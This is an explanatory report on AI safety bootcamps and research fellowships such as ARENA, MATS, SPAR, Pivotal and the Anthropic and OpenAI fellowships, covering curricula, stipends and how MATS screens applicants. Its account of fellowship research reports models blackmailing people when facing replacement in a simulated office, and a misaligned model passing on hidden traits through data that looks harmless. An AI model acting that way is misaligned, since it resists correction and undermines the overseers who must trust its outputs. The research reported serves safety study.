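The exercises were also easy to reuse, because a teaching assistant who took the course last year can run a good exercise that comes with a test. Redwood kept its material private at first and later shared it on request, which was enough for others to start. For example, the Cambridge bootcamp CaMLAB used a two-week curriculum based on MLAB and accepted people with no experience of machine learning, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*.

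ARENA went further and put all its material online. It explains that it has far more applicants than places, and that the field needs training that does not depend on getting a place in London. ML4Good has used parts of the material, and Oxford's ARBOx compresses it into two weeks. TARA, an Asia-Pacific programme, spreads it over 14 weeks of Saturday meetings and private study, according to *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*.

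Applications to ARENA doubled between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, even though people can study the material for free without attending. One participant in the summer 2026 run said the main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". ARENA's programme lead, James Hindmarch, has found that people struggle to work through the material by themselves. Completing it at one day a fortnight would take most of a year.

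ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses research organisations and several fellowships. Participants in summer 2026 rated being there 9.4 out of 10, higher than the teaching (8.7) or the exercises (8.1).

### What the exercises leave out

MLAB's participants were surprised by how little of the curriculum was about alignment. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on neural networks needs the same skills as any other work on them, so people might as well learn those skills directly. Graduates could use their training equally well to make AI more capable, a problem that Redwood and ARENA have dealt with mainly through admissions. ARENA selects for people likely to go into safety and advertises mostly where they will see it.

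A more practical objection is that the exercises are unlike research. Lovkush Agarwal was a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA and later became a research manager at MATS. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Agarwal points out that the exercises are small and self-contained and have a right answer, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try, how to design the experiment and whether the result means anything. The exercises also leave out much ordinary engineering. Participants mostly use the training settings they are given and get little practice in tuning them, cleaning data or choosing hardware.

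Agarwal would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects and make ARENA's current material an entry requirement. Hindmarch replied that people who already knew the material would probably learn more this way, but that few would arrive knowing it. He also noted that many programmes already offer research practice and few teach the underlying skills. Another commenter expected participants to spend much of each week relearning the relevant chapter. Hindmarch has the better argument about ARENA's place among the other programmes, since ARENA's graduates can go on to a fellowship for research experience. Agarwal's plan would suit people who have already done research, and there are more of them than there used to be. In summer 2026, eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from AI safety work or fellowships.

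Agarwal also suspects that ARENA's main effect is to show other programmes that its participants are good, since people from the much shorter ARBOx get into the same elite fellowships. Hindmarch said that ARENA had looked at borderline applicants and found that attending affected what they did next, but the analysis is unpublished, and he accepted that the credential could explain the difference. An ARBOx organiser reported that participants gave 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that the course had developed their technical skills, and much lower scores to statements about its value as a credential. Participants may misjudge this, since they notice what they learn but don't see how selectors read their applications.

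### Whether coding skill still matters

MLAB taught people to write machine-learning code when they still had to write it themselves. AI agents now do much of that work. Anthropic analysed sessions with its coding agent and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. If alignment research follows the same pattern, bootcamp exercises mostly teach the coding that researchers delegate to agents.

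One former ARENA participant, who has since completed MATS, drew roughly that conclusion in a reply to Agarwal. The participant said that the exercises had not improved their research much, that a week would be enough to cover the most valuable material, and that coding agents can fairly safely handle many of the details that fill the rest of the programme. They said the lasting benefits were confidence, friendships and contact with researchers.

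Participants seem to want training in coding with agents, which was among the most frequent requests when ARENA asked the summer 2026 group what else it should teach. The outline for the autumn run still included "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning", a phrase that was years out of date. Agarwal's proposed introductory week would cover coding agents properly, along with estimating computing needs and running code in isolation so that it cannot damage anything else.

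Building some things by hand may still be worthwhile. In the attention example, both mistakes produced a program that ran, and one made the training results look better than they should have. A coding agent can write the test that catches such a mistake, but somebody has to suspect a result that looks too good. Alignment researchers have another reason to check the code, because the agent that wrote it may be the same kind of system whose honesty they are testing. Universities also still set this sort of exercise. Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026) had students code a transformer almost from scratch. In Brown University's (2026) study of students in a course on programming with Claude, a majority worried that they did not understand their own code, and most feared that students would learn less if introductory courses worked this way. The students had spent a semester working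 with an agent, but their worries are not a measurement of lost learning.

ARENA participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn the material alone give little sign that AI tutors have made bootcamps redundant. Over the last three reported runs, the average estimate fell from 3.5 weeks to 2.4 for interpretability, but it stayed at about three weeks for reinforcement learning and ended slightly higher than it began for the basics of neural networks. These are guesses by small groups with different backgrounds, so they cannot settle the matter.

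Bootcamps that teach research judgement instead of coding may still be teaching skills that AI can automate. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents proposed their own training methods and data, and the best of these significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The agents worked towards public benchmarks, so people still had to decide whether the benchmarks measured the right thing.

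ARENA could most easily make room for work with agents by shortening its evaluations week. Participants thought they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, and only one of the 26 chose it as their favourite part. The week should not be cut entirely, because participants finished more confident in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning, and several of its critics wanted to keep it. Some of those critics asked for more guidance on what separates a good evaluation from a bad one, including baselines and statistical significance, which researchers need to understand whether they or an agent writes the code.

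## MATS and other mentored research fellowships

In a research fellowship, participants work on a question that nobody has answered yet. They can't check their results against unit tests, as they could in a bootcamp, so they depend much more on their mentor.

### A fellow's first twelve weeks

People apply to specific streams within MATS, each with one mentor or mentoring team, a research topic and its own places. For winter 2027, MATS asked mentors to rank their applicants and applicants to rank the streams, and used both rankings to decide whom to offer places. Fellows therefore have a mentor when they start, but they often don't have a project yet.

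How fellows get a project depends on the mentor, as the stream descriptions in MATS's *Summer 2026* show. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor in AI control offered several projects but would also consider fellows' own ideas. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations (the mathematics and philosophy of what makes something an agent), planned to discuss current research with the fellows and settle on a topic by the second week.

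The "megastream" is a group of mentors from several organisations who share one application. Its fellows start with a pitch session, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere present projects they would like to supervise. Fellows have about a week to try some of these projects before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on one project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes the main mentor and makes the main decisions. The trial week lets fellows drop an unworkable project after a few days, but choosing from mentors' pitches gives them little practice in coming up with their own research questions.

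Fellows in earlier cohorts had a similar mix of arrangements. According to MATS, about a quarter of summer 2023 fellows said they had total creative control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or took an assigned project, and the rest were somewhere in between.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, two or three hours is not uncommon. ARC's fellows also work in its office and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with its other researchers or learning about their work. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or 5% of a 40-hour week, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

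Research managers fill part of this gap. They meet most fellows every week to help them plan their work, get past obstacles and keep to deadlines. They also meet the mentors, so a mentor with several fellows can find out who is stuck before the next meeting. Many also help with grant applications, conference submissions or career plans.

Halfway through the programme, fellows submit a written research plan that must explain how AI could cause the harm they are worried about (the threat model), how their project would make that harm less likely (the theory of change), and what they will produce. Former participants and a staff member gave the summer 2023 plans an average grade of 74 out of 100. Fellows did better on the plan of work than on the threat model or the theory of change. The grades partly reflect how much effort fellows put into the plans, because some mentors had told them to put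 their research first.

Fellows can also give short, informal "lightning talks" each week and go to seminars and workshops. The programme ends with a symposium for researchers from the wider field. Fellows gave ten-minute talks there in 2023, and MATS now asks them for a poster.

### The extension

About three quarters of MATS fellows stay for an extension. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, which also gives current terms, the extension lasts six months by default, and fellows can later apply for another six. During the extension, fellows receive $7,680 a month for living costs and housing, plus $8,000 a month for computing, and can work in London, in Berkeley or remotely. MATS selects fellows for the extension based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far, and accepts about 80% of applicants.

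If three quarters of fellows stay for a six-month extension, fellows spend an average of four and a half months in the extension and less than three in the main programme. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend with it.

Most fellows need the extra time to finish a paper. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than at the start. When MATS followed up the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension, which then lasted four months, almost all said they had stayed because their research had only just gained momentum. About 75% went on to publish a paper, blog post or codebase. The share who had a paper accepted after peer review is less clear, because MATS describes its figure of 57% in one place as a share of the whole cohort and in another as a share of those who published, which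 would be about 43% of the cohort. Both figures are also uncertain because the two surveys had only 16 and 18 responses.

Mentors usually meet fellows less often during the extension, and the 2024 group found research managers more useful in this period than in the main programme. A third of the fellows achieved less than they had hoped, a third about as much, and a third more. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was "actually the most valuable part of MATS", because it left more time to explore and to work with people from other streams.

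### Terms and growth

The summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks from June to August in Berkeley and London, with some streams remote. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for training models and running experiments on them. MATS also covered housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, MATS is offering technical streams up to $16,000 a month for computing, more than twice the fellow's stipend. For summer 2027, the stipend is $19,200 and the computing budget is $24,000 for the whole programme.

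MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, but may accept 20 from an exceptionally strong candidate with other commitments. It arranges American J-1 visas for people coming to Berkeley. It suggests London to people who cannot get an American visa, but gives no visa support there.

In summer 2023, MATS paid a stipend of $40 an hour. It then asked former participants what they would have accepted, and the average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. More than a third said they would have come without a stipend. MATS cut the stipend to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, for the next cohort, and the savings funded about 18 more fellows. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because of the pay. The winter 2027 stipend is $6,400 a month, or $40 an hour, the same as in summer 2023 when not adjusted for inflation.

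The programme has grown with almost every cohort for which MATS has published numbers:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. It cost much more than the trial the year before. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists $1,008,127 in grants for it, or about $32,500 per fellow. MATS still began with online study in 2023, but by the following winter only one mentor, Neel Nanda, started that way. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows.

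There were four fellows per mentor in 2023 and nearly one mentor per fellow in summer 2026. Several mentors in the megastream may share one project, so fellows don't necessarily get four times as much attention now.

MATS added its autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December 2026, to expand the field's capacity for research and training.

### How MATS chooses mentors

The choice of mentors largely determines what fellows study, and mentors also choose the fellows. In 2023, MATS executives chose the mentors after reviewing a short form from each candidate. They considered how much the candidate's research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, whether it might open up a new approach, how experienced the candidate was, and what the candidate would do without MATS. They turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor that summer.

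By winter 2024–25 many more people wanted to mentor. MATS expected to have about 80 places, but the 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS's staff were not experts in every branch of the field, so they asked outside advisers to rate the mentor applicants. They listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 took part. The advisers came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of frontier laboratories, policy institutes and funders.

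The 12 advisers mostly rated prospective mentors in their own areas. They scored each applicant out of ten, and could add how confident they were, whether they had a conflict of interest and how many fellows the applicant should have. Every applicant except one who applied late received at least three ratings, and the median was four. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly in case the advisers shared biases. It then decided how many fellows each mentor could have. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and earlier fellows. The median fellow shared a mentor with two others, compared with one other the summer before.

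MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust" in which staff choose the advisers, the advisers help choose the mentors, the mentors choose the fellows, and the fellows often choose the projects. A reader on LessWrong objected that outsiders could not check how well the advisers were chosen, because MATS had published only totals, such as how many advisers worked in each field. MATS replied that advisers would be franker if they were anonymous, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous review is fairly recent in the history of science and has not done especially well. MATS later named some of the advisers, which was a reasonable compromise because funders can now see some of the people whose judgement MATS relies on, and advisers can still give a colleague a low score in private.

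Four ratings from people who know a prospective mentor's field are probably better than the impression of a few executives. But nobody has published a comparison of these ratings with how well the mentors later supervised. The ratings may mainly measure how highly advisers think of someone's research, and good researchers are not always good supervisors.

### What participants valued in 2023 and 2024

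MATS published unusually detailed surveys of its summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts. The programme has since doubled in size, so the surveys are now mainly of historical interest.

Asked how likely they were to recommend MATS, fellows in the summer cohort gave an average of 8.9 out of 10, those in the winter cohort 9.2, and those in a more recent cohort 9.4. The summer and winter cohorts rated their mentors 8.0 and 8.1. High scores are common among fellowships. Pivotal, whose fellows give it 8.8 for quality, says it takes such ratings "seriously but not too seriously" because they are easy to game and do not measure research.

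In summer 2023, 61% of fellows said that at least half of the value of MATS came from their mentor. In the winter, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part, and half of the others chose their fellow participants. The winter cohort lived and worked together in a former inn in Berkeley, and the median fellow left with five more professionals they felt able to ask for advice. People who took part remotely gained fewer contacts. MATS says that years later, former participants tend to value their connections with peers most.

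Fellows were less interested in group teaching. In summer 2023, about a quarter of them attended none of the four meetings of an alignment course, often because their mentors had set other reading. That summer's 23 guest seminars were also poorly attended. In the winter, MATS held about half as many seminars and replaced the course with seven discussions of AI strategy, but more than half of the fellows would have preferred fewer discussions. Fellows may have wanted to spend the time on their own research, which they had just started.

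Fellows disagreed most about staff support. In summer 2023, MATS offered optional sessions with five coaches, and 49 of the 60 fellows attended at least one. MATS asked them how large a grant they would have needed in place of the coaching. The average answer was $3,705, but the median was $750.

One fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed that it was not a typo. MATS did not say how many people answered, but a similar question about hours saved had about 30 responses, judging by its total and average. If the same number answered the question about money, the $40,000 answer made up more than a third of the total, and the average without it would be roughly $2,450. That is still three times the median, so this answer explains only part of the gap between the average and the median. Ten fellows used half of all the coaching hours. A few people benefited a great deal, and most found the coaching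 mildly useful.

The coaches initially kept what fellows told them from anyone who evaluated fellows, including mentors, so that fellows could admit to problems without harming their chances of an extension. In autumn 2023, MATS tried a new arrangement with Ethan Perez, a mentor at Anthropic, in which a staff member met each of his fellows every week, asked about the research itself, and sent him a summary. Perez liked it, and MATS adopted it for most streams under the name "research management".

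In the winter survey, fellows valued research management at a median of $1,000 and an average of $1,711. These figures are much closer together than those for coaching, as one would expect if most fellows got some help and few got a lot. The gap is also smaller because nobody gave a $40,000 answer, as happened with coaching. Mentors valued research management more highly, at a median of $3,000. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentors would have been able and willing to do the job better themselves, but 40% of the mentors who had a research manager said the manager could do with more research experience.

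Fellows lost some privacy, because a research manager who reports to the mentor cannot offer the same confidentiality as a coach, even though MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent. One reader of the retrospective suggested that fellows gradually take over writing the weekly reports, since researchers need to be able to keep a supervisor informed. A MATS staff member agreed that the skill mattered, but thought fellows had too little time to practise it in a ten-week programme. The extension would be a better time, since mentors are less involved then and fellows have to report more of their progress themselves.

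### Part-time and remote fellowships

In the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), mentors define and advertise projects, and applicants choose which to apply for. SPAR says its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, about 50% more than the previous round. Projects last three months and usually take 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours in total, compared with about 480 hours for a MATS fellow in the main programme alone.

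SPAR lets mentors commit as little as two hours a week. It looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so someone can start supervising at SPAR soon after finishing MATS. This is one reason SPAR can offer so many projects, but participants may have a supervisor who is still fairly new to research. Participants present their work at the end of the programme at an online event for organisations in the field. Some projects have led to papers at leading machine-learning conferences.

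AI Safety Camp, the other long-running part-time programme, organises participants in teams. At the first camp, in 2018, participants proposed the topics. Now a project lead proposes a topic and recruits a team, so participants get colleagues as well as a supervisor, and the lead gets practice running a project.

These programmes suit people who cannot leave a job or move to another country. But at five hours a week, a coding error that takes ten hours to fix uses up two weeks, a sixth of the programme.

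### Independent full-time fellowships

Pivotal is similar to MATS but smaller. About 25 fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI for nine weeks, and each meets weekly with an outside mentor and separately with a research manager. They usually produce a paper or a policy brief, and they keep ownership of their work. Pivotal advises applicants to look for a mentor whose research they like, since a good match can matter more than their background. It offers up to six months of further funding for strong projects. In the latest cohort it has reported on, about 90% of those who applied for this funding received it.

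At LASR Labs, also in London, small teams each write a paper with an experienced supervisor. Members can divide the work, which makes it easier to finish in 13 weeks, but each has less say over the paper's direction. ERA, in Cambridge, has given more weight to policy. In 2024 it planned to give about two thirds of its places to governance, including technical governance.

Constellation, the Berkeley office that hosted Redwood Research's bootcamp, runs the Astra Fellowship, which has competed with MATS for the same people. In winter 2023–24 the two programmes ran at the same time and paid the same rate, and one MATS fellow said they would have gone to Astra if MATS had not existed. Some MATS mentors would also have supervised for another programme. Astra now lasts five months, about as long as MATS plus the first two months of its extension.

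### Fellowships that laboratories run

More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on experimental questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic says its researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their supervisor. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing and wants a public result, such as a paper. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship.

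OpenAI's fellowship is newer, and its first round runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, and each fellow has an OpenAI mentor (OpenAI, 2026). By the end, fellows should have produced something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or at Constellation.

Fellows get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. They can study how these models behave, but to study a model's internals they have to use one whose weights are public. In this respect they have no advantage over fellows at MATS or Pivotal, although they can ask their mentors about the technology.

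A company that supervises safety research may prefer topics that do not embarrass it. OpenAI's announcement of its safety fellowship attracted this kind of suspicion from the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing is not evidence about the fellowship itself, which has yet to produce results.

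Anthropic's fellows helped to test 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic, in a simulated office where each model could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with the simulated company's. Anthropic published the results, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company might still turn down some projects before anyone outside heard of them.

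Independent fellowships only partly avoid this problem, because many of their mentors work for the same companies. A fellow in the MATS megastream may choose a project pitched by an Anthropic researcher and complete it under their supervision, much as an Anthropic fellow would. The main difference is that MATS also has mentors from nonprofits, universities and governments, and can choose which companies' researchers to include.

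| Programme | Time | Who sets the topic | Who supervises | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | The mentor, in advance | A mentor, who gives 2–10 hours a week | A project to present at a final event |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, full time | Mentor, fellow or both, depending on the stream | A mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager | A research plan and a symposium presentation |
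| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full time | Applicants choose a mentor by research interest | An outside mentor and a research manager, both weekly | A paper or policy brief |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Anthropic's researchers pitch; fellows choose and adapt | Anthropic's researchers | A public result, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | OpenAI names priority areas | OpenAI's researchers | A paper, benchmark or dataset |

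### What a few months can produce

Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023 with Evan Hubinger as mentor. The resulting paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, describes a way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. According to MATS, the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

To make a model less sycophantic, for example, the researchers take a set of questions with two possible answers, one that flatters the user and one that doesn't. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces as it reads the answer. For each question they subtract the second set of activations from the first, and then they average the differences:

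v = average of (activations with the flattering answer − activations with the other answer)

Most of what the two texts have in common cancels out, so v is roughly the direction that corresponds to flattery. If a layer had only two activations instead of thousands, and their average was (3, 1) with the flattering answers and (1, 2) with the others, v would be (2, −1). The researchers add a multiple of v to the layer's activations while the model writes its reply. A positive multiple makes the model more sycophantic, and a negative one makes it less so.

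They tested the method on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and making things up. It generally changed the model's behaviour in open-ended replies as well as in multiple-choice answers, with little loss of general knowledge. It also had an effect when added to instructions or extra training meant for the same purpose.

The project suited a fellowship well because Meta had released Llama 2's weights to the public that July, the calculation takes little compute, and a researcher can see within hours whether a vector works. Panickssery posted early results during the eight-week research phase, and the full paper appeared in December, about three months after that phase ended. Many other MATS projects have also produced a promising result during the fellowship and a paper later.

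Anthropic's fellows worked on "subliminal learning". They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write number sequences unrelated to owls. When they trained a second model on those sequences, it also developed a preference for owls. A misaligned model could likewise pass on its misalignment through data that looked harmless, even after the researchers had filtered the data carefully.

The effect appeared only when both models had started as copies of the same base model. This is probably because the numbers carry small traces of the first model's weights, and training on them moves a copy of the same model in the same direction. A hidden message about owls is a less likely explanation, because other models should have been able to pick it up too. This matters because developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and they cannot rely on reading that text to find out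 whether it is safe.

In both projects, the basic experiment was simple enough for a fellow to repeat many times in a few weeks. The projects are among the best-known results from either programme, so they are weak evidence of what a typical fellow achieves. Readers also cannot always tell how much a fellow contributed to a paper. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which MATS features on its home page, has 19 authors, and MATS names only one of them, Meg Tong, as its own. MATS's count of more than 220 publications likewise includes both papers that fellows led and papers to which they contributed less.

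MATS staff wrote in 2023 that they expected the programme to do more good through fellows' later careers than through the research they did during it. Some mentors discouraged fellows from aiming for a paper, so that they would change direction often and develop better judgement. One reader replied that good original work during a fellowship was still the best early sign of a good researcher, but that a fellow might also do well because the mentor had supplied a ready-made project. If so, a paper on a topic the fellow chose is better evidence of research judgement than an equally good paper on an assigned topic.

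The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, gives researchers more time for questions that take years to answer. Applicants need a substantial body of work, but it need not be published or public. The residency has three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people from neighbouring fields, such as a professor of machine learning on sabbatical. Anchor is a two-year staff post for people who want to develop their own research agenda without doing a doctorate or a postdoc. Incubation is for founders of a new research agenda or organisation. MATS says it wants residents to take risks without worrying about an unconventional outcome. It expects to make its first offers in late December 2026.

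## How applicants are selected and how well selection predicts performance

At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, but they can't each read two thousand applications, so staff and language models cut the list down first. The fullest public account of this process is MATS (2026), an analysis of five cohorts dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website, but it probably comes from inside the organisation because it uses MATS's application records and mentors' ratings of their fellows. Its numbers agree with the rounder ones on MATS's website. For example, it gives the share of applicants selected for summer 2026 as 5.7%, and MATS's advice to applicants gives a range of about 4–7%.

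### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

That summer MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. Streams had previously reviewed their own applicants, although the cohort just before also had a partial central review. The numbers at each stage come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
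|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Attracted interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model then removed people who clearly fell short, about one in ten. It also gave each applicant a recommendation for every stream, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". These were only advice, but mentors could see them later, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*

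Language models also graded the second stage, using written criteria. It removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage. Those who remained applied to particular streams, and mentors could set them a work test (a sample task), interview them and rank the ones they wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

Of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. These rates are hard to compare because many people chose several tracks. Someone who chose both theory and empirical research and got an offer counts as a success in both, whichever stream made the offer.

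MATS tried to measure motivation as well as ability. Applicants ranked a list of AI risks by importance, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking, as MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes. The test is easy to mark, but the score doesn't show whether an applicant has thought about the risks or guessed which answer MATS prefers. It may also penalise applicants who have good reasons to disagree.

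MATS changed the process again for winter 2027, adding a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning to the first stage. Empirical applicants then had to pass one or two more tests before applying to any stream, so fewer people wrote stream applications that no mentor would read.

### How the score works

For empirical applicants, the second stage produced a single score. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula (10.0 is MATS's number for the summer 2026 cohort):

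score = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

technical = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant.

This example uses a 10-point scale because it is easier to follow than the real scale of 0 to 4. Suppose an applicant gets 8 for research, 6 for machine learning, 8 for software, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Machine learning, software and mathematics combine into a technical grade of 3.0 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 6.4. If the research is directly relevant, the total score is 4.00 + 2.24 + 1.05 = 7.29. If it is adjacent, the research part falls to 3.40 and the total to 6.69. If it is distant, they fall to 2.40 and 5.69.

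Relevance therefore matters more than any technical skill. Perfect 10s in machine learning, software and mathematics would raise the score of the applicant with distant experience only to 6.95, still below what the same person would score with directly relevant research and ordinary technical grades. MATS says it welcomes strong researchers from other fields, but under this formula a physicist scores well below someone with equally good research on language models.

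The exact weights seem to matter less. MATS calculated the weights that would best have matched mentors' choices, and these matched slightly better than the formula's weights, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The machine-learning grade, which makes up half of the technical grade, did not improve the match.

### How well the score matches mentors' choices

The usual measure of such a match is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a score that always puts the ranked applicant higher gives 1.

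Across all empirical applicants the AUC was 0.82, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* This figure is partly circular, because the score helped to decide whom mentors saw. An applicant removed for a low score counts as unranked even if some mentor would have been delighted to have them. Among the 791 empirical applicants who did apply to streams, the AUC was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.72. (The funnel has only 638 empirical applicants at this stage, probably because it defines the stage differently.)

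The score works better at the bottom than at the top, as the results for each fifth of the empirical applicants show:

| Applicants by score | Reached stream review | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest fifth | nearly 100% | 29% |

About two thirds of the applicants whom mentors ranked had scored in the top fifth. But mentors left 71% of that fifth unranked, so a high score did little more than get an application read.

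MATS made an exception for 118 applicants with low scores and advanced them to stream review, where mentors ranked 11% of them. Another 14 low-scoring applicants advanced because of their coding test results, and mentors ranked five. By comparison, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. These groups are small and MATS did not choose them at random, but the results suggest that the cut-off removes some people mentors would want.

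A single score also has to serve mentors who want different things. Streams in interpretability favoured mathematics and research experience, while those in AI control favoured software skills and soft skills. In streams that evaluate models' capabilities, soft skills counted slightly against an applicant.

Many empirical streams also used a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed a fictional research problem. An applicant for the following cohort recalls suggesting hypotheses and deciding which to follow up first. Among the 393 people who took the test in summer 2026, it matched mentors' choices about as well as the main score did (AUC 0.63 versus 0.62). According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom grade. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the test probably measures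 something the main score does not.

MATS flagged 24 of the 393 for misusing AI on the taste test. Their average mark was as high as that of applicants in the top grade, but mentors ranked only three of them. MATS now bans applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a test allows it, although language models will grade the applications. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* warns that it may disqualify applicants who break this rule.

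### Predicting how fellows perform

A score that matches mentors' choices can save mentors time, but it could still predict research performance poorly if mentors choose badly. To check this, MATS compared applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. MATS had no ratings yet for summer 2026, so the evidence comes from earlier cohorts, which applied under a different process.

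The coding test did worst. In those cohorts MATS used a standard test from the company CodeSignal, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports these results:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

These correlations compare the order of fellows' marks with the order of their ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that better coders always got better ratings, and 0 means that ratings showed no overall tendency to rise or fall with marks. Applicants with high marks were clearly more likely to get into MATS, but among those admitted, marks did not predict mentors' ratings. Each cohort is too small on its own to rule out a modest positive correlation. The average across cohorts, weighted by size, is about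 −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.05, so a modest positive correlation among admitted fellows is unlikely.

MATS recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but has kept one and changed what it covers. The autumn 2026 version involved evaluating the output of language models, with an AI assistant available, and the winter 2027 version takes three to five hours. Nobody knows yet whether the new tests predict performance better.

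A model using all of MATS's application data explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. Variance measures how much the ratings differ from one fellow to another. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* summarises the result as less than 25%, but its own table shows more than that for two of the three cohorts. The true figures for those two are probably lower than the table shows, because the model used at least seven pieces of information about each of 55 to 67 people, and seven random numbers per person would explain more than a tenth of the variance by chance.

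The most consistent predictor was the central reviewers' grade for an applicant's publication record. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that this grade was related both to mentors' ratings and to whether fellows published afterwards. The second result is unsurprising, because people who have published before tend to publish again.

One early test compared the main score for summer 2026 with actual work. Eighty-seven applicants did a take-home task designed by Anthropic, and their main scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with their results on the task (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). The score may have been useless or mildly helpful for predicting those results.

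### Mentors' ratings as a yardstick

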